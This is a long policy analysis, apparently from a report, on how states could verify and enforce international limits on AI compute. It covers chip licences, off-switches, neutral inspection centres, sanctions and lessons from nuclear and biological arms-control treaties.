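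China may also have had commercial reasons for its suspicion. In January 2026 its customs officials reportedly stopped shipments of the more powerful H200, which Washington had just cleared for export. Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer*, relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, said that officials had also told Chinese companies to avoid the chip unless they strictly needed it, and gave no reason. A shared standard can resolve a government's technical doubts only if that government wants them resolved, so a better certificate won't change Beijing's mind if it mainly wants to build up its own chip industry.

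### Two checks on one device

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal how the host country designs its weapons. The host worries that the instrument will record too much, and the inspectors suspect it has been rigged to give the answer the host wants.

Arms-control specialists call the host's check certification and the inspecting side's check authentication. Marleau (2015) defined both terms for a meeting in Beijing, in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*. Certification gives the host confidence that its sensitive information will stay secure, and authentication gives the inspecting side confidence that the reported result is true. "Host certification" is a clearer term for the first, because a FIPS certificate concerns a product's security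 in general rather than the protection of a host's secrets.

An information barrier can satisfy both sides. PNNL, an American government laboratory, describes it as technology and procedures that keep classified information from inspectors while still allowing an accurate assessment. For example, an instrument might take a detailed measurement but display only a green or red light. Britain and Norway began developing a simple, fairly cheap barrier together in 2007, according to the UK Government (2010).

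The two checks can interfere with each other, because each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days in advance. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and then stored it between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that host certification is a prime opportunity to tamper.

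Joint design and random selection can let rival states trust the same instrument. The two sides develop it together, so both know how it should work, and build several identical copies. The host examines all of them. The inspectors then choose one at random to use and others to take home and dismantle. The copies they take home have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take three back to their laboratory. If the host has tampered with one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it. The host does best by tampering with two, which gives a 13% chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take back only clean ones. But there is also a 53% chance that at least one rigged copy reaches the laboratory. These figures assume that the laboratory would recognise the tampering. The method also does not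 protect against a flaw that one side slipped into the joint design, since every copy would have it.

A data centre is a harder case than a warhead inspection. The instrument measures a warhead briefly, but a guarantee processor would spend years near the owner's secrets and in the owner's possession. The nuclear record also suggests that agreement could be slow. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, wrote that research on the two checks had gone on for 30 years. Even so, New START allowed only simple neutron counters, which are far less complex than any processor.

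### Who should design which part

Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to produce a FlexHEG design that rivals could trust. States could scrutinise an existing design, create a new one together, or combine parts from each bloc.

Using an existing design would probably be cheapest and quickest, and an international body could adopt one as an interim standard. But commercial designers usually assume weaker attackers and rush to release their products. Their security functions may also be tied so closely to the rest of the chip that other manufacturers can't copy them. Aarne and Petrie prefer to start from open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security hardware, and seL4, which publishes the core of an operating system. These projects have limited resources, but governments could easily fund them.

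This approach best suits the firmware, the software and the logical design of the guarantee processor. Reviewers can examine these after the fact and, in some cases, prove mathematically that they meet their specification.

The secure enclosure is a better candidate for a new joint design. Physical protection is less established as a science than cryptography, and it is harder to prove that a wall or sensor has no subtle weakness. Engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other, so a material or sensor chosen without good reason would stand out. Aarne and Petrie don't estimate the cost or schedule of this work. The main burden would probably be the time needed to build prototypes and let both sides attack them.

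If the two sides could not work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use without a matching backdoor in the other. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. The processors could also combine random numbers from both sides, so that a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG in one would not make the result predictable.

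Dividing the supply this way has a nuclear precedent. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes an instrument in which the host provides the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspectors provide that hardware's firmware. Each side also brings its own unit for receiving the result.

Redundant processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, to protect the circuit that compares their outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. That would make it even harder to remove heat from the chip. Redundancy also gives each bloc a way to stop the device, which would lock if the bloc made its processor produce a wrong output.

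Aarne and Petrie give the example of redundancy raising security overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. For a $25,000 chip, the overhead would rise from $1,250 to $2,500, adding $125 million at a site with 100,000 chips. Ten per cent is more than the FlexHEG researchers expected buyers to accept for an ordinary regulation, so redundancy would probably need strong political backing.

In a cheaper variant, each bloc would design the enclosures for the other's chips, so each would have a reason to make the enclosures hard to open. The same arrangement would not work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the processor it designed and use that flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

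### Relying less on the chip

All three approaches require rivals to agree on the hardware before they can verify anything with it. Baker and colleagues propose to spread the risk over six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One uses security functions built into AI chips. Two use devices outside the chip. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

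If the three technical layers each missed half of all violations independently, together they would miss only one in eight. But they are not fully independent, because the taps and the sensors both need a trusted computer cluster to analyse their data. A state that compromised a shared cluster could defeat both at once, leaving only the third layer, which would miss half of all violations. Similarly, a small and loyal team could defeat all three layers that rely on people.

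Harack and colleagues concentrate on devices outside the chip, which don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Rivals could therefore build them together in an older factory or check them afterwards. Each rival could also supply a device to record the same traffic, with only the owner's device keeping a readable copy. If a third country supplied a third device, the one whose record differed from the other two would probably be faulty.

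Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Hardware in the developer's data centre produces cryptographic fingerprints of the code and data it handles, and both sides receive the fingerprints.
2. The developer keeps the original code and data secret.
3. For a check, the developer sends the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor.
4. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints and run the inspecting side's tests, which the developer cannot see.
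5. Both sides receive the results, and the neutral data centre deletes the originals.

The fingerprints could come from confidential computing, a security feature of some current AI chips that hides code and data even from the machine's operator, or from new network hardware. Recording all traffic between individual chips would be impractical, so Harack and colleagues suggest recording what enters and leaves a group of chips. Even then, a developer might hide information in data that looks like noise. The scheme is also harder to apply to AI systems that use the internet, because the inspecting side can't control what happens outside the data centre.

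The neutral data centre would ideally be in a third country, and nothing would enter or leave it without both sides' consent. Each side might reserve the right to wipe the data centre's memory in an emergency. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately but acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They call the facility "a major crux" for AI verification. A successful attack on it could expose the secrets of every developer it was checking, so starting construction early would achieve little unless the security research kept pace.

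The table compares these methods. The assessments of readiness come from Baker and colleagues, except for the neutral data centre.

| Method | Readiness | What the host could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the AI chip | Some are already common, but rivals can't yet rely on them; insecure chips may need replacing | Potentially everything the chip processes, if it has a backdoor |
| Network taps | Weaker versions could fit existing chips; devices and analysis need development | Code, data and model weights passing between chips |
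| Analog sensors | Could fit existing data centres; estimates of normal power use need work | Size and timing of computations, and more if readings are very detailed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up | Whatever employees report |
| Interviews | Precedents exist | Whatever employees disclose under questioning |
| National intelligence | Precedents exist | Whatever agencies discover, without the host's consent |
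| Neutral data centre | Unsolved security problems | All the originals sent there, if its security fails |

The methods that are ready to use depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The methods that could check computations precisely also handle the most sensitive data. Sensors are a reasonable compromise for an early agreement because they reveal less than network taps and don't require anyone to trust the AI chip.

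Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, compared with several years for new functions inside chips. The shorter estimate is a best case, since they also say the difficulty, cost and timing of network verification are still uncertain. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. The five-year estimate is more plausible than the one of several months, because states would have to agree on the devices as well as build them.

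### What a broken attestation means for the standard

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated the attestation systems of widely used commercial processors. A signed report from a chip in a rival's data centre is therefore weak evidence unless inspectors have some other reason to believe nobody has tampered with the hardware. Harack and colleagues say that both of their approaches, including the one that uses existing chips, would need physical inspection and continuous monitoring.

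Ansari draws an analogy with the IAEA's work and concludes that governance hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance rather than absolute tamper-proofing. Any state that breaks into chips on a useful scale should leave traces, and inspectors should find them in time.

How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on the rule they are enforcing. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. An owner who disabled the monitoring on 1,000 H100s the day after an inspection could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit before the next monthly visit. If the limit were 100 times as high, inspectors could find the tampering in time even if they visited only once a year.

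Frequent electronic contact could shorten the time that devices go unchecked between visits. Harack and colleagues suggest that each device answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would make it difficult to take the device apart unnoticed. As with location checks, a missing response would not prove tampering, and a copied key would defeat the test. Aarne and Petrie also propose that each FlexHEG device log when it is switched on and off, so that inspectors can ask about unexplained gaps.

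Tamper evidence is better suited to enforcing limits on training than to protecting a finished model. Breaking a training limit takes many chips and a lot of time, whereas finding a broken seal after a model's weights have been stolen will not get them back.

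## What happens when a breach is found?

A broken seal or a missing server is only evidence, and somebody still has to decide what to do. The options depend on who broke the rule. A government can fine or prosecute a company under its jurisdiction, as the United States does with smugglers. If a government trains a forbidden model in its own data centre, no court can fine or prosecute it, so other states have to respond.

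### The range of responses

The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe. The times are rough, because nobody has yet used most of these measures against owners of AI chips.

| Response | Who can act | How soon it takes effect | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn certificate | Certification body | At the next sale | Manufacturers that need the certified market |
| Refused export | Government of the exporting country | At the next shipment | Buyers with no other supplier |
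| Unrenewed operating licence | Whoever holds the signing keys | When the current licence runs out, in days or weeks | Chips with a working licence mechanism, in any country |
| Facility shutdown | Operator or host government | Minutes after someone cuts the power | Known sites whose host government cooperates |
| Sanctions | Individual states or the UN Security Council | Weeks to years | States and firms that depend on foreign trade |
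| Sabotage or attack | Other states | Hours to months | Known sites, at the risk of war |

Withdrawing a certificate leaves every installed chip running. It is a suitable response to a design flaw but a poor one to an owner's misconduct. If one buyer opened its chips, cancelling the certificate for that model would punish the manufacturer and all the honest buyers.

Refusing exports is better targeted, but it works slowly. A company that had just filled a large data centre with chips could ignore the refusal for roughly three or four years, until those chips were no longer useful for frontier AI.

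A shutdown is much faster. Koopmanschap and Barten propose powering off chips whenever monitoring cannot establish what the chips are doing, and checking continuously that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator would shut down the whole facility, which is practical because one person can cut the power to every chip from a single point. They expect this to work even if every subtler check fails. That is plausible when the offender is a company whose government supports the agreement. But their analysis leaves out sovereignty, and a government that was itself the offender could expel the inspectors and restore power.

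For such cases, Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans as ordinary forms of pressure, followed if necessary by disruption of the dangerous project. Their draft treaty allows hours or days for rulings on disputes. A ruling could require a party to give up hardware or recommend "Protective Actions" by other states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft, would instead require the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice.

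The MIRI deadlines suit its low limit on training. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need 12 days to reach that limit, so it could get there during a two-week argument over the evidence. But a network failure can look like tampering, and a quick decision is more likely to be wrong. Governments cannot undo a mistaken military strike the way they can lift mistaken sanctions.

### How an operating licence works

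An operating licence can stop chips already sold, and a new licence can start them again. CNAS and RAND described the idea in January 2024. That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) set out a minimal version that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update.

Each licence is a small file signed by the regulator. It names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip uses the licence as follows:

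1. At start-up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
3. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

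The serial number stops an owner from using the same licence twice, and a separate counter stops the owner from going back to older firmware that doesn't check licences. The most secure place to record used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so a chip could keep running for that long after the regulator stopped issuing licences. An owner could also stockpile licences, so Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

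Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six, and deployment up to a year. He acknowledged that firmware alone would not withstand physical attacks, though these might be expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect firmware that disables chips in unauthorised places to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but would still keep export controls.

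RAND's version, which slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it, would make a smuggled server nearly useless. It would constrain the owner of 100,000 H100s less, since they would still have the equivalent of 1,000 at full speed. If the slowed chips could work together efficiently, they could reach MIRI's proposed limit in the same 12 days. A complete stop is therefore safer under a very low limit on training, while slowing chips to 1% may be enough for export controls.

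### Off-switches inside the circuits

A firmware licence relies on one check, so an attacker only has to defeat that one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes Petrie's later design, which repeats the check in thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance.

Most of a block is the circuit that verifies signatures. This circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of those in an H100.

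The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the chip needs new permission to start again. Shielding it from outside signals doesn't help the owner, because the chip stops when permission doesn't arrive. In the main design, the blocks contain only the authoriser's public key, so they hold no secret to extract. An attacker would have to alter most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and most common editing tools can't work on features as small as those of advanced chips. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical discovery could not unlock the whole chip.

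The authoriser's private keys then become a more attractive target. A thief could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence. Licences could last for days, so that a broken network connection would not stop honest users.

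Data centres with no outside connection pose another difficulty, because the blocks have to send random numbers to the authoriser. Petrie estimates the size of this message at about 10 kilobytes. If all 10,000 blocks sent a 128-bit number, the total would be 160 kilobytes, and a security officer might worry that the message contained other data.

Nobody has built this design yet, and in April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as needing research. He considered licences closer to use if they relied on security functions already in commercial chips. Yet four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, and three include firmware licences. Until somebody builds a prototype and tests it against attack, negotiators should plan on inspectors carrying out any shutdown.

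### Who should hold the switch

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. If one government could stop every advanced chip in the world, it could use that power in a trade dispute as easily as against a dangerous training run. Other states would have good reason to refuse such chips, even if they agreed with the safety rules.

Aarne and Petrie would share the power among several approvers, probably major states or groups of states. The factory would put each approver's public key into the chip's guarantee processor. The threats this protects against depend on how many approvers must sign. With five approvers, the possibilities include the following:

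| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of the five approvers could be enough for an operating licence, so that a chip would stop only if all five refused. This is strong protection against political abuse, but an approver that broke the agreement could keep licensing its own chips, and a single stolen key would defeat the system. If all five had to sign, a thief would need all five keys, but any one approver could stop everybody's chips.

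A majority requirement is the most sensible of the three for enforcement, because no single party could keep its own chips running after a breach or shut down a rival's. It offers less protection with only three approvers, since any two could act against the third. No prototype of such shared control exists, and Ansari lists unanswered questions, including who would choose the approvers and what would happen if one did not reply.

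### What a veto protects and what it blocks

Approvers would also control the rules that a FlexHEG device enforces by itself, such as a limit on training. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approver must sign a change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, and a device locks if it has not installed the next set by then. This prevents an owner from keeping older, less strict rules.

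The veto stops a majority from slowing down the type of chip that one country uses most, or from threatening to do so unless that country shares its technology. But it also means that the government least worried about a risk decides whether there will be a rule against it.

A veto can also block enforcement. Suppose one approver secretly finds a way to make its chips ignore the rules. The others discover this and write an update that fixes the flaw, but the offender refuses to sign it. When the old rules expire, everyone else's chips lock while the offender's keep running.

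Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules so that the other chips keep working, though this does not repair the flaw. A group large enough to grant an extension could also cheat by agreeing to stricter rules in public and secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but a state might claim that the chips that failed to report had been lost in transit. Refusing operating licences to those chips would prevent anyone from using them, whether or not they had really been lost.

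Another remedy is a fallback set of rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. When the current rules expired, the chip would revert to the fallback instead of locking. Small clusters could still run any computation, and larger ones might run models the approvers had already accepted as safe. A dispute between governments would then halt frontier research but leave most existing services running. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a fallback would be very difficult to build into early devices, which would have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones.

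### When breaking the agreement pays

Whether states comply also depends on what they expect to gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie model this as a game between two powers, each of which can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side discovers the other's breach, it too abandons the agreement, and the two race to build the most powerful AI.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let d be the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and p the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe.

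| | Side that cheats first | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 1 | 1 |
| One cheats | W × (1 − d) × p | W × (1 − d) × (1 − p) |

The agreement is stable if cheating is worth less than complying, which means W × (1 − d) × p < 1, or equivalently p < 1 ÷ [W × (1 − d)].

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, complying is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating is therefore better than complying only if the chance of winning, p, is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. A state with a 60% chance of winning would expect 0.81 from cheating, so it should comply. With an 80% chance it would expect 1.08, so cheating would be the better choice unless a sanction lowered that expected value by more than 0.08.

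If the risk of catastrophe, d, is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, however good the chance of winning. From the inequality, that threshold is d = 1 − 1/W, where W is the value of winning. If W is 1.5, the threshold is one in three. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly give the threshold as 1/W. If W were 5, the agreement would be safe at any risk above 20% by their formula, but the correct threshold is 80%.

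The result is sensitive to how much a state wants to win.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | The agreement is stable if the cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, cheating is worthwhile even for a state with only a 50% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 as a compromise. A government content with its position would put W near 1, while one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But the decision to cheat depends on the risk that the country's leaders perceive. A president who saw no danger and valued winning at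 2 would cheat if the chance of winning were above 50%.

Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that losing to a rival is probably better than extinction. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in their main example would fall from 74% to 61%. Their claim that agreements "could be stable given reasonable parameters" is fair, but agreements would be unstable under other reasonable parameters. The model assumes that every discovered breach ends the agreement. In practice, a state caught in a small violation could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust.

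The model is a reason for caution about automatic enforcement. If an agreement relies on verification alone, a state that detects cheating can respond at once, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that learns to bypass the controls gains a larger lead because its rival's chips remain locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable, although if one collapsed, it could start a very fast race on unrestricted chips.

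### Inspectors report, states decide

Nuclear inspectors report a suspected breach but do not punish it. Their report goes to the head of the IAEA, who passes it to a board of 35 states. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

The IAEA's board has referred North Korea to the UN Security Council twice. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites because its measurements contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, then announced that it would leave the NPT. The board referred the case on 1 April, less than two months after the demand, but the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and again announced its withdrawal,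 and the board referred the case again in February 2003. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

The inspectors had done their job, and the governments caused the delay. In 44 months, the time between the second referral and the sanctions, a site with 1,000 H100s could train more than 100 models at MIRI's proposed limit. MIRI's draft might not avoid such a deadlock, because it would let the United States and China veto decisions about themselves.

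North Korea also used the NPT's exit clause, which requires three months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) would let a state leave an AI agreement on four months' notice after extraordinary events, mainly in case a country outside the agreement came close to building frontier AI. Without that danger, it would recommend no exit clause, partly because of how states have used the NPT's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets a notice period of six months. A notice period gives other states time to respond only if the departing state keeps to the rules until the period ends.

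An exile group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later, both without the Council's approval. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Attacks on data centres could likewise destroy some chips and end the inspections that located the rest.

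The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Similarly, a chip with an operating licence stops unless its approvers keep renewing its permission to run. Sanctions depend on other governments to enforce them, whereas a chip with a secure off-switch would stop even if Russia and China objected, provided that too few approvers were willing to renew its licence.

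## What fails when a treaty lacks certification or review at manufacture?

Sanctions and off-switches help only when somebody notices a breach, and some combinations of rules make breaches easy to miss. The table gives the easiest way to evade each combination of certification, treaty and review at manufacture, assuming that any treaty lets inspectors into declared data centres.

| Certification | Treaty | Review at manufacture | Cheapest way to evade |
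|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Buy chips openly |
| Yes | No | No | Buy through a shell company, or from a maker the market rule doesn't cover |
| No | No | Yes | Buy from a factory in a country that admits no inspectors |
| Yes | No | Yes | Buy from such a factory, or resell approved chips abroad |
| No | Yes | No | Under-report production and dispute whatever inspectors find |
| Yes | Yes | No | Make extra chips and leave them out of the records |
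| No | Yes | Yes | Design a chip whose monitoring functions are easy to disable |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Use chips that left the factory before the rules began |

These entries are judgements, since governments have not yet tried most of the combinations on AI chips. American export law is moving toward a market rule without a treaty, which is the combination closest to current practice.

### A treaty without an agreed test

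A treaty can ban large training runs without specifying how to establish that a chip complies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that verification then has no benchmark. Suppose inspectors find that the meter on a group of chips recorded nothing for nine days. They suspect tampering, but the owner blames a fault. A certification standard could have specified in advance how often meters fail without tampering, what traces tampering leaves and which laboratory decides. Without one, the two governments have to argue about how to judge the meter as well as what happened during the nine days.

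The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute of this kind over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Each side used seismic waves to estimate the size of the other's explosions. But the waves lost less energy in the rock under the main Soviet test site than under Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists disagreed. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. The treaty took effect in 1990 with an agreed measuring procedure.

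Parties to a chip treaty could also disagree about which chips it covers. After the United States limited exports of AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, whose slower connections put them just below the limit. Aarne and Petrie judge that a new definition in October 2023 covered the relevant chips, and that smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. The US could revise its own definition within a year, but treaty members would have to negotiate each revision, and one of them might already be making the chip in question.

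Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip and the factory procedures to an annex of their draft treaty, because a chip's function is hard to tell from its appearance. The annex would have to specify much of what a certification standard would.

A treaty can still work without certified chips if it doesn't rely on what the chips report. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that aren't ready. Inspectors can count chips, watch the doors and check the cables even if nobody has tested the chips' security. The MIRI draft takes this approach and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, which puts the burden of proof on the owner and is a good way to deal with the nine missing days.

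But somebody has to decide how much assurance is enough. The MIRI draft gives that decision to the technical body, and the United States and China can each veto what it decides. If the United States vetoed the shutdown of an American data centre, the argument over assurance would start again. A treaty without certification can still be useful, but it therefore needs more inspectors and leads to more disputes. This burden is smallest for a rule about the number of chips in a building and largest for a rule about what the chips compute.

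### Approved chips from an unwatched factory

Suppose instead that the parties have agreed on a standard and certified a design, but accept manufacturers' production counts without checking them. If a plant produces one million chips in a year and reports 990,000, the 1% undercount leaves 10,000 chips outside the registry.

10,000 H100s would cost $250 million at Burga's price of $25,000 each. At half speed, they could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations in just over a day, and Belfield's threshold of 10^26 in about four months.

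A plant could hide 10,000 chips with a small change to its scrap figures. If 75% of its dies work, it needs about 1.33 million dies to get one million good ones. If it reported that only 74.25% worked, 10,000 good chips would be recorded as scrap. An auditor would not find that figure suspicious in itself, since the share of working dies varies from month to month.

Inspectors at declared data centres wouldn't notice either, because every chip on their list from the registry is there. Neither the seller nor the buyer reports the sale, so their reports agree. If the buyer spreads the chips over ten buildings, each site is also too small for satellites to detect reliably.

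How accurate the count must be depends on the treaty's threshold. The table assumes H100s running at half speed for a year.

| Training threshold | Source | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Share of one million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Scher and colleagues | About 32 | 0.003% |
| 10^25 operations | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | About 320 | 0.03% |
| 10^26 operations | Belfield | About 3,200 | 0.3% |

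A 1% undercount is too large for any of these thresholds. If the plant repeats it every year, it grows to 30,000 chips after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters monitoring at the factory, officials need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Without factory review, they would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

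The factory could also alter the approved design, and attestation might not reveal the change. According to Aarne and Petrie, breaking a rule on AI development would take many compromised chips, but a few would be enough to break a rule on fine-tuning or deployment.

Treaty inspectors could partly compensate for the lack of checks at manufacture by taking random chips from declared data centres to a laboratory for examination. This is a reasonable substitute for checking designs at the factory, but it cannot reveal overproduction, because the extra chips would not be in declared data centres.

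A plant like TSMC's would find it hard to overproduce chips alone. It would need extra memory from another company and a buyer able to assemble servers in secret, and any of these firms might reveal the scheme. The risk of secret overproduction is greater where one government has influence over the designer, the plant and the memory supplier. Comparing the plant's output with memory deliveries could expose the undeclared chips, but that comparison is a form of review at manufacture.

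### Factory inspectors without a treaty

Governments already station inspectors in private plants in their own countries. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless an inspector is on site. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could pass similar laws for chip and memory plants without waiting for China. Inspectors in those three places would cover most of the world's production of advanced AI chips.

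Even a perfect count of the chips made in Taiwan would not cover Chinese plants. Huawei's planned output for 2026 was sixty times the number of chips missing in the undercount example.

The count would also become less useful once chips left the cooperating countries, because buyers elsewhere would have no duty to report resales. A better count would not have kept TSMC's dies from reaching Huawei either. China would have little reason to believe American and Taiwanese inspectors who reported that no plant was secretly supplying the Pentagon.

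Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could keep inspectors outside a designated missile plant in the other's territory for thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but could not go inside the plant. This arrangement protects trade secrets well, but it would work less well for chips. 10,000 bare H100 dies weigh only about 15 kilograms and would fit in a suitcase, so inspectors would have to go inside the plant and count them.

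### Anthrax, uranium and diesel cars

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a treaty with neither an agreed test nor inspectors. It took effect on 26 March 1975 and bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, but before it took effect had also set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

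In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but had no right to visit the site, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the UN Security Council. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only after one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible for the outbreak. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

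This is strong evidence that a government may sign a treaty and secretly violate it on a large scale. It also weakens the argument that a secret AI project would need too many people to stay hidden. But the comparison exaggerates how badly a chip treaty without inspectors would do, because a laboratory can grow a stock of bacteria from one vial with ordinary equipment, while only a very specialised factory can make more chips. In another respect, violations of a chip treaty are harder to detect, because a forbidden training run doesn't cause an outbreak that alerts other countries.

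Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections of its declared nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit and at sites it had not declared. They uncovered the programme in 1991, after the Security Council gave them much wider powers following the Gulf War.

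*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Verification at the time focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Full accounting also began only once uranium was pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it did not cover earlier steps such as Iraq's extraction of its own uranium from phosphate ore. A treaty under which chips were counted only once they reached data centres would have a similar gap.

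AI chips differ from Iraq's enriched uranium in how easily a state can make them in a secret factory. Iraq's main enrichment method dated from the 1940s, and its engineers could make much of the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can now build a covert plant for frontier AI chips, because they are too large and complex to hide. Inspectors at known chip factories would therefore see a much larger share of production than inspectors at Iraq's declared sites did. This makes factory review more promising for chips than it was for uranium, as long as every country with such a plant takes part.

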